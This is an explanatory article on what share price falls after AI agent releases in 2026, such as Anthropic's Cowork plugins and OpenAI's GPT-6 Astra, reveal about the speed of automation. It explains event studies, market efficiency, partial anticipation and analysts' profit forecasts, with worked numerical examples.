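# What stock market reactions to AI releases reveal about how fast AI agents will spread

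## How can a share price say anything about automation?

Shares in software, data and legal-information companies fell sharply in early February 2026, days after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a set of plugins for Cowork, its AI agent for office work. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* describes one plugin that handled contract review, compliance tracking and the sorting of non-disclosure agreements, which is close to what some of the companies whose shares fell sell. Many people read the falls as a forecast. They reasoned that investors were risking their own money, so they must have expected agents to take over a lot of office work soon.

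That reading could be right, but a share price reflects how much money investors expect a company to make, and inferring the speed of automation from that takes several steps, each of which can fail.

### What a share price contains

A share entitles its holder to a slice of what a company will pay its owners in future. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), a public guide to the work of the economics laureates Eugene Fama, Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, gives the standard theory: a share is worth the payments that investors expect from it, with distant payments counting for less than near ones. As a formula,

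P = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the price, C₁ is the cash investors expect one year from now, C₂ is the cash they expect two years from now, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and bearing risk. At a rate of 10%, a payment of $10 due in ten years is worth $3.86 today.

Suppose investors expect a company to pay $10 a share every year forever. If they want a 10% annual return, the share price will be $100. If they start to expect $9 a year instead, the price drops to $90. The price also drops, to about $91, if they still expect $10 but now want an 11% return, perhaps because the industry's future looks harder to predict. Someone who sees only the price cannot tell whether investors expect the company to earn less or just want a higher return.

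A share price should move only on news, meaning the gap between what happened and what investors already expected. If investors could see today that a share would rise next month, they would buy it today, and the rise would happen now. The size of a fall therefore depends on how surprised they were. Suppose a rival's AI product would cut the value of a $100 share to $80, and investors think a launch is 70% likely. They will pay about $86 beforehand. When the launch comes, the price falls from $86 to $80, or 7%, although the product cuts the share's value by 20%. Investors had probably priced in some of the damage in this way before the plugins came out. Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported that shares in software-as-a-service companies, which rent out software by subscription, were down 15% for the year by 18 January, after the release of Cowork itself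 and twelve days before the plugins.

### Capability, diffusion and displacement

Commentary on these falls tends to conflate what a model can do (capability), how quickly firms put it to use (diffusion), and which firms end up richer or poorer (displacement). In Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), for example, the Schroders analyst Jonathan McMullan said in one sentence that AI is advancing fast, that businesses can do more with fewer staff, and that this threatens companies that charge for software per user. The first claim could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

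A product release mostly shows what an agent can do. For example, it might show that an agent can review a contract, but not how many legal departments will let it.

Measuring diffusion requires a different kind of data. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They counted tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and classed a token as agentic if it belonged to a response that ended with the model calling an outside tool. The agentic share rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. That is very fast, but the share overstates how far agents have spread through the economy. OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its users probably lean towards developers. Agents also use more tokens per request. In a sample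 from the second half of 2026, the average agent request consumed 48,282 tokens and the average coding request 61,007, against 9,477 for everything else. Agents' share of tokens is therefore much larger than their share of requests, and neither is a share of working hours.

Share prices reflect displacement, which can raise or lower a firm's value depending on the firm's position. If the contract-review plugin does the same job as a legal research publisher's product, the publisher may lose subscriptions and value as customers switch. This is product displacement. A law firm that uses the plugin may need fewer junior staff to do the same work. This is labour saving, and it can raise the law firm's value, at least until clients notice and ask for lower fees. The same agent, spreading at the same speed, could therefore push one share down and the other up. An incumbent (an established firm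 whose product the technology might replace) can also build agents into its own product and charge for them. In *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, a commentary named after the nickname for the software sell-off, Henriques (2026) lists Salesforce, Booking and IBM among the firms thriving with AI.

There is some evidence that investors are pricing something other than how much of a job AI can technically do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates how closely each firm's share return moves with growth in total AI use, then uses employment data to convert the firm estimates into estimates for each occupation. Existing measures of occupations' exposure to AI explain less than 2% of the variation in these occupation estimates. Part of that gap may be measurement error, since the step from firms to occupations is coarse. Still, the weak relationship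 is a reason to doubt that a ranking of share price falls is also a ranking of automatable jobs.

### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall on the day of an AI release proves little by itself. The standard way to separate the effect of the release from other movements is an event study, which measures how far a share moved around a dated event beyond what the wider market would predict. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) surveys the method and describes its steps.

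The researcher first chooses the event and the event window, which is the set of days over which the price move is measured. The window usually covers at least the day of the announcement (day 0) and the day after, because some announcements come after trading closes. A window of only those two days can miss a slower reaction. Anthropic announced the Cowork plugins on Friday 30 January, and the share price falls that made headlines came two trading days later, on Tuesday 3 February (day 2). A longer window catches slow reactions but also picks up more unrelated news.

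Next comes an estimate of what the share would have done anyway. The usual tool is the market model:

R = a + b·Rm

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of the whole market, which researchers measure with a broad index such as the S&P 500. b captures how strongly the share follows the market, and a is the share's typical return on a day when the market does not move. Researchers fit a and b to earlier data, say the 120 trading days before the window. They leave out the window because the event would distort the estimates.

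The abnormal return (AR) is whatever the model leaves unexplained:

AR = R − (a + b·Rm)

Take an invented software company with a = 0 and b = 1.2. On the day of a release the market falls 1% and the share falls 8%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so AR = −8% − (−1.2%) = −6.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return (CAR). With two more invented days:

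| Day | Market | Share | Predicted by the model | AR | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | −8.0% | −1.2% | −6.8% | −6.8% |
| 1 | +0.5% | −1.0% | +0.6% | −1.6% | −8.4% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +3.0% | +1.2% | +1.8% | −6.6% |

The last step is to check whether a CAR of this size could be due to chance. Suppose the part of this share's daily return that the market does not explain has a standard deviation of 2%. The day 0 move is 3.4 times that, which is hard to attribute to chance. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over three days it is about 3.5%. The three-day CAR of −6.6% is only 1.9 times that, so the evidence of an effect is borderline over this longer window.

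One firm's return on one date is weak evidence, so researchers average over many firms and events. MacKinlay's example uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. He sorted them by how far earnings were above or below analysts' average forecast. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% for shares with good news and −0.68% for shares with bad news. It was −0.09%, indistinguishable from zero, where earnings were close to the forecast. Returns therefore reflected the surprise in the earnings, as expected in theory. Prices also started moving early, and shares with good news already had a CAR of 1.0% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, about as much as they gained on the day itself. AI releases often follow previews and rumours, so a short window may well miss part of their effect too.

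*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the same method to AI-agent news of 24 February 2026, using 31 companies and a window from the day before to the day after. In a regression across those companies, vendors that earn their money from maintaining and modernising old computer systems had a CAR about 2.6 percentage points lower. The standard error was 1.3 points, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and with eight vendors in the sample it is suggestive at most.

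### Why trust prices, and how far

An event study can show that a share fell by more than movements in the overall market explain. The fall is evidence about the future only if investors can judge companies' prospects well.

The argument that share prices carry information about automation rests on the efficient-market hypothesis. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Investors acting in their own interest move prices towards this state. A fund manager who works out that a plugin will badly damage a publisher's business can sell the publisher's shares before others catch on, and this selling pushes the price towards what the manager knows. This works as long as enough investors are well informed. With thousands of them studying the same companies, a price can reflect more knowledge than any single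 expert has. Borri and colleagues rely on this when they use share returns to gauge which firms are most exposed to agents. MacKinlay points out that direct measures of productivity may need months or years of observation, while a price responds within days. This speed is most of the attraction for anyone trying to judge how fast agents will spread.

The event study developed alongside the evidence for market efficiency. Researchers studied price moves around stock splits as early as the 1930s, but the modern method dates from the late 1960s, chiefly from a 1969 paper by Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll. A split replaces each share with several smaller ones, so by itself it doesn't change the company's cash. For 940 splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959, they fitted the market model to monthly returns and added up the unexplained part from 29 months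 before each split to 30 months after. The total rose before the split and then, on average, stayed flat. They argued that investors took a split as a sign of higher dividends to come and adjusted the price straight away. Dividends did then grow faster than the exchange average in 672 of the 940 cases. In the rest, the shares lost within a year about what they had gained in the five months before the split.

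So investors were right on average, and too hopeful in more than a quarter of the cases. Their errors cancel out over 940 mostly unrelated splits, but the big agent releases are few and affect many of the same firms, and nobody will know for years whether investors reacted correctly. The split study is good evidence that prices respond quickly to news, but much weaker evidence that any particular response to an AI release is the right size.

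Fama did not think the hypothesis was literally true either, and called it an "extreme null hypothesis". Most economists could accept a milder version, that prices contain both information and noise. Shiller found in 1981 that share prices swing far more than companies' later dividends can justify. Black (1986) suggests in *Noise* that this happens because many people trade on what they mistake for information. Better-informed traders profit at their expense, but never bet enough to correct the price fully, because a larger bet means more risk and they cannot be sure that their own information is new. Prices tend to drift back towards value, but often too slowly for anyone to see. Speaking to Reuters about the plugins, portfolio manager Mike Archibald said, "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later." By October, software shares had reached new highs for the year, according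 to Sunil (2026) in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, though better earnings forecasts also played a part.

Black also gave a rough size for the noise. He proposed calling a market efficient if prices are within a factor of two of true value, a threshold he admits is arbitrary, and guessed that almost all markets pass this test at least 90% of the time. RELX, the owner of the legal database LexisNexis, lost almost half its share price between its February 2025 peak and 3 February 2026. By Black's standard, both prices could have come from an efficient market even if the company's true value had not changed.

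## Which stocks fell when AI agents were released, and by how much?

The stock falls that people blame on AI began before agents, with the homework-help company Chegg in May 2023, but most happened in 2026. Reports often give different figures for the same fall, because a fall measured at midday may be quite different by the close, and a total in dollars depends on which companies and days are counted. The table uses full-day falls where reports give them, and marks figures from the day's lowest point as lows.

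The table also separates product releases from companies' own results. Investors learn from a release what an AI system can do, but when a company reports or forecasts a change in its sales, they have to guess how much of the change is due to AI.

| Date | Trigger | Type of trigger | Firm or index | Move | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Warning that ChatGPT was slowing sign-ups | Own results | Chegg | −48% | 1 day |
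| 28 Feb 2024 | Klarna's figures for its AI assistant | Another firm's use of AI | Teleperformance | −14% (low −29.3%) | 1 day |
| 12 Jan 2026 | Claude Cowork | Product release | Intuit | −16% | 1 week |
| | | | Adobe, Salesforce | more than −11% each | 1 week |
| Late Jan 2026 | Quarterly results | Own results | Microsoft | −$357 billion | 1 day |
| | | | SAP | −15% | 1 day |
| | | | ServiceNow | −10% | 1 day |
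| 3 Feb 2026 | Cowork plugins of 30 Jan | Product release | LegalZoom | −19.7% | 1 day |
| | | | Thomson Reuters | −16% (low nearly −18%) | 1 day |
| | | | RELX | −14% | 1 day |
| | | | Wolters Kluwer | −13% | 1 day |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Product release | FactSet | −10% | 1 day |
| 12 Jan–23 Feb 2026 | Several releases and results | Mixed | S&P Software & Services Index | −25% | 6 weeks |
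| 18 June 2026 | Lower revenue forecast | Own results | Accenture | low −20% | 1 day |
| 8 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Product release | ServiceNow | −5% | 1 day |
| | | | Salesforce, Intuit | −4% each | 1 day |
| | | | S&P 500 software and services index | −1.4% | 1 day |

### Chegg and Teleperformance

Chegg rents out textbooks and sells homework help by subscription. On Monday 1 May 2023, its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that sign-ups had met expectations early in the year, but that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was now slowing growth in new customers. The shares had closed at $17.60, and BNN Bloomberg reported that they fell as much as 38% after hours, to $10.91. On Tuesday they fell more than 49% during trading, according to Fortune (2023), and 48% for the day, according to Higher Ed Dive. They lost another 7% on Thursday and closed at $9.44.

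No AI company had released anything that day. Chegg's quarterly revenue was 7% lower than a year earlier but about $2.4 million above analysts' expectations, so the bad news was in the warning and the forecast that came with it.

Shares in Teleperformance, a French company that is the world's largest employer of call-centre staff, fell after an announcement by Klarna, a Swedish payments firm. *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that Klarna announced on 27 February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The assistant used OpenAI's technology and had handled two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in its first month. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

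Teleperformance's shares fell the next day, but sources differ on how far. Masoni, Hamel and Turpin (2024) reported a low of €94.28, down 29.3%, and a price of €107.90, down 19%, at 14:15 GMT. Both imply a previous close of about €133, so the two figures differ only because they are from different times of day. *Klarna, AI and the Teleperformance share price. A festival of fake news* (En-Contact, 2024) gives a fall of 14% for the whole day, and 11% for Teleperformance's rival Concentrix. *Teleperformance Shares Plunge to a 7-Year-Low Amidst AI Fears* (Fisher, 2024) gives the fall as 29%, which is the figure at the low, and adds that the shares were still down 16.5% at the close on 4 March. Teleperformance (2024) put out a statement on the day of the fall, saying that its current business did not justify the pessimism.

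Klarna's announcement described an AI system that Klarna was already using, so it was neither a product release nor a report of Teleperformance's own results. Investors inferred the effect on Teleperformance themselves, and its shares fell.

### The Cowork episode

Software shares were falling well before Anthropic released Cowork. From 29 October 2025 to 5 February 2026, Oracle fell nearly 50%, and ServiceNow and AppLovin each fell more than 40% (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, barely changed over roughly the same months.

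Cowork came out on 12 January. It could build spreadsheets from screenshots, write reports from notes and organise data on the user's computer. Over the following week, shares in Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, fell 16%, their worst week since 2022, and Adobe and Salesforce shares each fell more than 11%, according to The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026).

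In late January, several large software companies then reported poor quarterly results. ServiceNow's shares fell 10%, those of the German company SAP fell 15%, and Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value in a single day, 29 January (Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Microsoft's cloud business had grown more slowly, which made investors more nervous about its heavy spending on AI. In the same week, Google began rolling out Project Genie, a tool that generates interactive worlds from text or images, and shares in video-game companies fell.

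On Friday 30 January Anthropic released 11 plugins for Cowork. A plugin tells the agent how a company wants a kind of work done, and which tools and data to use. One helped users write further plugins, and the other ten covered

- productivity
- company-wide search
- sales
- finance
- data analysis
- legal work
- marketing
- customer support
- product management
- biology research.

Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes a modest launch, a research preview for paying users. Each plugin was saved on the user's own machine, and better support for sharing across a company was still to come. The legal plugin handled contract review, briefings and standard replies for in-house lawyers, and Anthropic told users on its website to have a licensed attorney review everything it produced. According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*, the plugin had nothing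 to do with legal research, the core of the legal businesses at Thomson Reuters and RELX.

The big falls came on Tuesday 3 February. The reported fall for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, depends heavily on the time of day. Digital Look reported the shares down 8.3% at 12:30 GMT, before North American markets opened, and Reuters reported a fall of nearly 18% later in the day. Morningstar gives 16% for the day. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* repeats the 18%, as do many later accounts.

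RELX was down 11% at 12:30 GMT and 14% by the end of the day, while Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of legal and professional information, was down 8.8% and then 13%. Thomson Reuters fell by a similar amount, although Morningstar estimates that it makes 45% of its operating profit from legal products, compared with only 10–13% at RELX and Wolters Kluwer. LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, closed down 19.7%.

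Companies with little or no legal business also fell. FactSet, a financial data provider, lost 10.5%, Morningstar lost 9%, and the London Stock Exchange Group, which has a large data business, lost nearly 13%. In advertising, Omnicom closed down 11.2% and Publicis fell over 9%, though Publicis also published its results that day. Reinicke, Easton and Ren report in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* that Ares, KKR and TPG, investment firms that own software companies or lend to them, each fell more than 10% at their lows. The S&P 500 closed down 0.84%.

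Asian markets reacted on Wednesday 4 February, when the Japanese firms NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu fell between 7% and 11%, according to Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). India's index of software exporters fell 6%, its worst day in nearly six years. In Europe, the London Stock Exchange Group was down another 6% that morning, and RELX and Wolters Kluwer were down almost 3% each. Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* that most of the American companies recovered part of their losses that day.

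On Thursday 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could run teams of agents in parallel and which Anthropic promoted for financial research. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the same day. In *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, Nolan (2026) reports a 10% fall at FactSet and sharp falls at the credit-rating firms S&P Global and Moody's and at the exchange operator Nasdaq. Thomson Reuters lost another 5.6%. That morning it had published results roughly in line with forecasts and raised its dividend. Singh and Ahmed reported gains in Europe that day of 5.8% at the London Stock Exchange Group, 2.9% at RELX and 2% at Wolters Kluwer.

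Software shares rebounded on Friday, but Thomson Reuters still ended the week down 20% in Toronto, its largest weekly fall ever. HubSpot, Atlassian and Zscaler, which sell software to businesses, each lost more than 16%.

On 20 February Anthropic also released Claude Code Security, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and shares in security companies fell. The S&P Software & Services Index lost 25% between Cowork's launch on 12 January and 23 February, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Those six weeks also included all the January results, share price falls at IBM and logistics firms, and a gloomy essay from Citrini Research.

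The index did not reach its low until April. Yicai (第一财经), in *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (2026), measures a fall of more than 33% from the peak in late October 2025. The two declines overlap, so their percentages cannot be added.

### $285 billion, $830 billion and $1 trillion

Articles about the plugins quote several figures for lost market value, often interchangeably, although the figures cover different companies and different days.

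| Loss in value | Companies covered | Days covered |
|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February |
| $611 billion | 164 companies in those three sectors | 2–6 February |
| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January–4 February |
| More than $950 billion | The same index | 28 January–midday on 5 February |
| About $1 trillion | The same index | 28 January–close on 5 February |
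| Almost $1 trillion | Companies in an iShares software fund | Seven days to 4 February |

The first figure comes from Reinicke and colleagues, writing for Bloomberg. It covers one day and includes asset managers and financial companies that no software index would contain. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* mistakenly attributes it to the S&P software index. The $611 billion figure, also from Bloomberg, covers the whole week, including Friday's rebound.

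The next three figures are for the same index during one losing streak. ITPro puts the loss at $830 billion after six sessions. Singh, in *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption*, reports that the index was down 2.8% and the loss was above $950 billion during Thursday's trading. By the close that day, the index was down 4.6% and the loss had reached about $1 trillion.

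The other trillion-dollar figure comes from *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026), published on Thursday morning before American markets opened. It covers the companies in an exchange-traded fund, which holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. The fund's list of companies differs from the S&P index's, so the two figures agree partly by coincidence.

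Both counts begin before the plugins came out on 30 January. The S&P index's trillion-dollar loss includes the $357 billion that Microsoft lost on 29 January after reporting its results, and that is more than a third of the total.

The size of the sector's fall also varies by measure. On 3 February the S&P software index lost about 4%, the iShares fund 4.6%, Goldman Sachs's basket of software shares 6%, and JPMorgan's software index 7%. Indices that give the largest companies the most weight fell less, partly because Microsoft lost only 2.9% that day.

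Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reported that the iShares fund had lost more than 14% in six sessions, following a 15% drop in January. Those sessions ran from 27 January to 3 February, so adding the two losses would count four sessions twice.

### Accenture in June, Astra in September

Accenture, the consulting firm, had its worst day on the stock market on 18 June, nine days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, but the immediate trigger was Accenture's own forecast. Dina (2026), in *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*, reports that the shares fell by as much as 20% during the day. The change in the forecast looks small by comparison. Accenture now expected revenue to grow by 3–4% in 2026, down from 3–5%, because clients were cutting their spending on technology (Traderzeitung, *Vertrauensentzug für Accenture an der Wall Street!*,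 2026). Dina attributes the fall to fear that AI will hollow out consulting, and also mentions damage from the war in Iran. Hours before the fall, Accenture had agreed to buy three cybersecurity companies for $4.18 billion.

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as an agent for whole office tasks, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. On Tuesday 8 September, the first trading day after the Labor Day holiday, ServiceNow fell about 5% and Salesforce and Intuit about 4% each. The S&P 500 software and services index lost 1.4%, its second fall in a row, compared with about 4% on the day of the plugin falls in February. Yicai reported that investors had been buying software shares less than two weeks earlier, after good results from Salesforce and the data company Snowflake.

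The wider market also fell on 8 September, but by less. The S&P 500 lost 0.58% and the Nasdaq 0.32%, according to CFi.CN's *AI新模型重燃软件股危机 标普500承压下跌* (2026). Chipmakers rose, with Intel gaining 9% and Qualcomm 3.2% after both agreed to develop custom AI chips with Amazon.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell more than 3% on 14 September, a week after the Astra falls, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Unlike the earlier falls, which hit companies that AI might replace, this one hit a supplier of AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it.

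## Can a fall in price be converted into a date?

A share price adds up expected payments over all future years, so very different beliefs about timing can produce the same price. We therefore can't get a date from the February falls alone, such as the year by which agents will be doing a legal researcher's work.

Take an invented software vendor that will pay its owners $5 a share next year. Investors expect the payment to grow by 4% a year forever, and they discount future payments at 9%. When payments grow at a constant rate g, the valuation formula shortens to

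P = C₁/(r − g)

so the share is worth 5/(0.09 − 0.04) = $100. The fraction of that value that comes from payments after year T is

((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T = (1.04/1.09)^T

This works out at 79% for payments after year 5, 63% after year 10 and 20% after about year 34. Most of what a buyer pays for is therefore far in the future, as it is with real companies. Siddarth S reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Goldman Sachs estimated profits more than ten years away make up about 75% of the S&P 500's value, near a 25-year high. Investors call this distant part the terminal value. Companies say little about it. In recent earnings calls, only 5% of S&P 500 firms discussed financial figures more than five years ahead.

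Now suppose an AI release takes the vendor's price from $100 to $80. Any of these four beliefs would justify the fall:

| | Belief | Share of value lost | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The vendor will certainly lose everything after about year 34 | 100% × 20% | Nothing changes for decades, and even its 20-year bonds hold their price |
| b | There is a 32% chance that it loses everything after year 10 | 32% × 63% | Bonds due after year 10 fall, earlier ones don't, and the share swings widely on AI news |
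| c | There is a 25% chance that it loses everything after year 5 | 25% × 79% | The same, with the split at year 5, and customers avoid contracts that run longer |
| d | Its payments will be 20% lower from now on | 20% × 100% | Forecasts of next year's profit drop by about 20% at once |

In general, the percentage fall in a company's share price equals the chance of the loss, times the fraction of profits lost, times the share of the company's value that comes from profits after the loss starts. Getting a date from the fall therefore requires assuming the first two numbers, which people often do without noticing.

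A 20% fall in price does rule out some beliefs. If investors were certain that the vendor would lose everything after year 10, the share would fall by 63%. If they expected no loss until after year 34, it would fall by less than 20%, even if they were certain that the vendor would then lose everything. At these growth and discount rates, investors must therefore expect some of the damage before then. The remaining range of dates is far too wide for planning.

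The loss could also be gradual. If investors cut their growth forecast from 4% to 2.75% and change nothing else, the price again falls to $80. Goldman estimated that one percentage point less long-term growth would take about 15% off the combined value of S&P 500 companies, including their debt, and 29% off that of high-growth companies. If software firms belong in the high-growth group, a cut of less than one point would roughly account for the 25% that the software index lost in the six weeks after Cowork's launch. An investor could make that cut without expecting agents to replace any particular product by a particular year.

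Later price moves help distinguish some of these beliefs. Under belief (b), the $80 price averages a 68% chance that the vendor survives and is worth $100 with a 32% chance that it has only ten years of payments left and is worth about $37.50. The price should move a long way towards one of these values as news comes in. Under belief (d), investors have nothing left to find out. Share options, which traders use to insure against large moves, should therefore cost more under (b). Because survival is the likelier outcome under (b), a later recovery would not show that investors had been wrong to worry.

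### When investors saw the news coming

The example so far assumes that the release was a complete surprise. If investors partly expected it, part of the fall happened earlier, which researchers call partial anticipation. In the earlier example of a launch that investors thought was 70% likely, the share fell only $6 on the day, from $86 to $80, although the product reduced its value by $20.

Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, give the correction:

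E = (price after − price before)/(1 − π)

E is the full effect and π is the probability that investors gave the event beforehand. Here (80 − 86)/(1 − 0.7) = −$20, as it should be. The hard part is knowing π. Their main example is the 2004 American presidential election, for which they could read π from a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. On the afternoon of election day, leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chances by about 30 points, and futures on the S&P 500 fell about 0.7%. Dividing 0.7% by 0.30 implies that a Kerry victory would have lowered the market by 2.3%. That night Bush's chances rose 65 points and the futures rose 1.3%, which implies a gain of 2.0% from a Bush victory. The estimate averaged over half-hour steps was 2.1%.

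They then worked out what a researcher without those odds might have found, by combining nine reasonable event windows with three guesses at Bush's chances (30%, 50% and 90%). The 27 estimates ran from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one was 2.1%. Averaging over many elections did not solve the problem. An earlier study had given the Republican candidate a 50% chance in every election from 1928 to 1996. On that assumption, a Republican victory raised share prices by 1.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. With the odds from historical betting markets, the gain was 3.0%. Averaging over many AI releases without accounting for which ones investors expected would probably understate their effect in the same way.

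Price reactions to AI releases are harder to correct for investors' prior expectations than reactions to elections. By the next morning Bush had won, so the probability had gone to nearly 100%. After the Cowork plugins came out, investors still didn't know whether agents would take a large part of RELX's business, and their estimate had only moved from one probability to another. In the invented vendor's case, raising the chance of losing everything after year 10 from zero to 10% takes the price from $100 to $93.75. Raising it from 32% to 40% takes the price from $80 to $75. Both are falls of 6.25%, but the final probability is four times as high in the second case. A reaction measures how much a belief changed, so an observer can't work out what investors now believe without knowing what they believed before.

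Researchers on company takeovers have dealt with this problem for decades. Malatesta and Thompson (1985), in *Partially anticipated events*, modelled how share prices react to news that investors partly expect, and applied the model to acquisitions. *Revisiting Acquirer returns* states that short event studies mostly capture a revision of earlier probabilities, and only part of the reaction to the deal itself. Bennett and Dam (2018), in *Merger Activity, Stock Prices, and Measuring Gains from M&A*, estimate that the hope of a takeover already accounts for 10% of a typical American firm's share price. They also estimate that the part of the takeover premium already in the price before the announcement is about a third as large as the part that appears on announcement.

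That hidden part depends on a steady flow of takeovers, about 5% of listed American firms a year. Investors have similar reason to expect a steady flow of AI releases, and software shares had been falling since late October 2025, about three months before the plugins. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) lists limited anticipation among the method's assumptions, meaning that the event must not affect returns more than a known number of days before it happens. Nobody knows that number for AI agents. A researcher who fits the market model to the last months of 2025 may mistake part of the reaction for the share's normal behaviour.

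A small reaction is therefore hard to interpret. Software shares fell much less after GPT-6 Astra than after the plugins, perhaps because investors thought Astra mattered less. But investors may also have expected an agent like Astra since February, in which case prices already reflected most of the expected damage. Vendors' shares could even rise after a release that improves agents, if investors had expected a bigger improvement.

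### What profit forecasts add

Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of each company's profits for the next few years, and data providers average them into a consensus. Because these forecasts stop well before year 10, they can help separate early losses from later ones. For the invented vendor, the first three years' payments make up 13% of the value. Belief (d), a permanent cut from now on, would lower the forecasts for those years immediately, while the other three beliefs would leave them unchanged. If the price falls but the forecasts don't, and investors believe the forecasts, then investors expect the loss to come after the years the forecasts cover.

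Prices and profit forecasts did diverge in early 2026. Dhillon (2026), in *StarMine Spotlight (#006)*, a note from the data provider LSEG, found on 17 February that the software and services shares in the S&P 500 had fallen 26.8% from their high, and the median company 37.6%, while forecast profits for the next 12 months were at a record. The ratio of price to those forecast profits, called the forward price-earnings ratio, had fallen from 32.6 in late October to 22.7, which accounted for the entire fall in price.

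Forecasts of software profit growth in 2026 differed, perhaps partly because they covered different companies. LSEG's figure was 13.4%, Bloomberg Intelligence's was 14.1%, according to Advisor Perspectives, and JPMorgan was quoting 16.8%, according to Bizz Buzz's *JP Morgan Flags Potential Buying Opportunity After Software Stocks Slide* (2026). None of these figures is a sign that analysts expected agents to take much business from software firms that year.

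Goldman Sachs (2026) concluded in a March report that investors were worried about terminal value. Its strategist Ben Snider noted that near-term forecasts had risen after strong results for the last quarter of 2025. He calculated that the old multiple of about 35 corresponded to expected revenue growth of 15–20% a year, and the new one of about 22 to profit growth of 5–10%. Gabriela Borges, who covers software companies at Goldman, said that software shares fell in 2022 because interest rates rose, whereas this fall was "squarely anchored to terminal value debates".

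Microsoft can skew sector averages because it makes up about 55% of the industry's market value. It also sells cloud computing to AI developers, so its profits could grow while agents hurt smaller vendors. The number of companies with rising forecasts is a better guide because it counts Microsoft only once. LSEG scores companies on how analysts are revising their forecasts, and it gave 17 of the 30 bullish scores and three bearish ones. Even for those three, forecasts of 2026 profit had fallen by only 2.1% on average.

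JPMorgan's strategists had the same prices and similar forecasts but came to a different view of how soon investors expected the disruption. They wrote in February that markets were pricing in "near-term AI related disruption" at unrealistic levels. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, also thought investors were assuming a near-term "doomsday scenario", according to Struta (2026). JPMorgan and the other bank agreed about what analysts expected but disagreed about whether investors believed it. The same price fits a feared loss that was years away, if investors trusted the forecasts, or one that could have been due within months, if they thought the forecasts were wrong.

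Analysts may also be slow to update their forecasts. Dhillon suggested that investors might be pricing in profit warnings that had not yet reached the consensus. The worry is reasonable because analysts rely on what companies tell them, and a company that is starting to lose customers has little reason to announce it early.

If analysts had missed damage that was due in 2026, they should have cut their forecasts during the year. Instead the forecasts rose. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that LSEG's figure for the sector's 2026 profit growth went from 13.4% in mid-February to 13.8% at the end of March and 20.6% by early October. If anything, the analysts had been too pessimistic about 2026. This is partial evidence that the February prices did not reflect fears of near-term damage, or that those fears were mistaken.

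Good results in 2026 don't count against the terminal value reading, because a company could still be ruined by 2036. Goldman's interviewer asked Borges whether better results might only postpone the case against software firms. She answered that a company would have to show that its results held up because of a lasting advantage, such as data that rivals can't collect. Some market professionals do name dates. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat. He based that date on his view of computing supply, and could not have worked it out from a share price.

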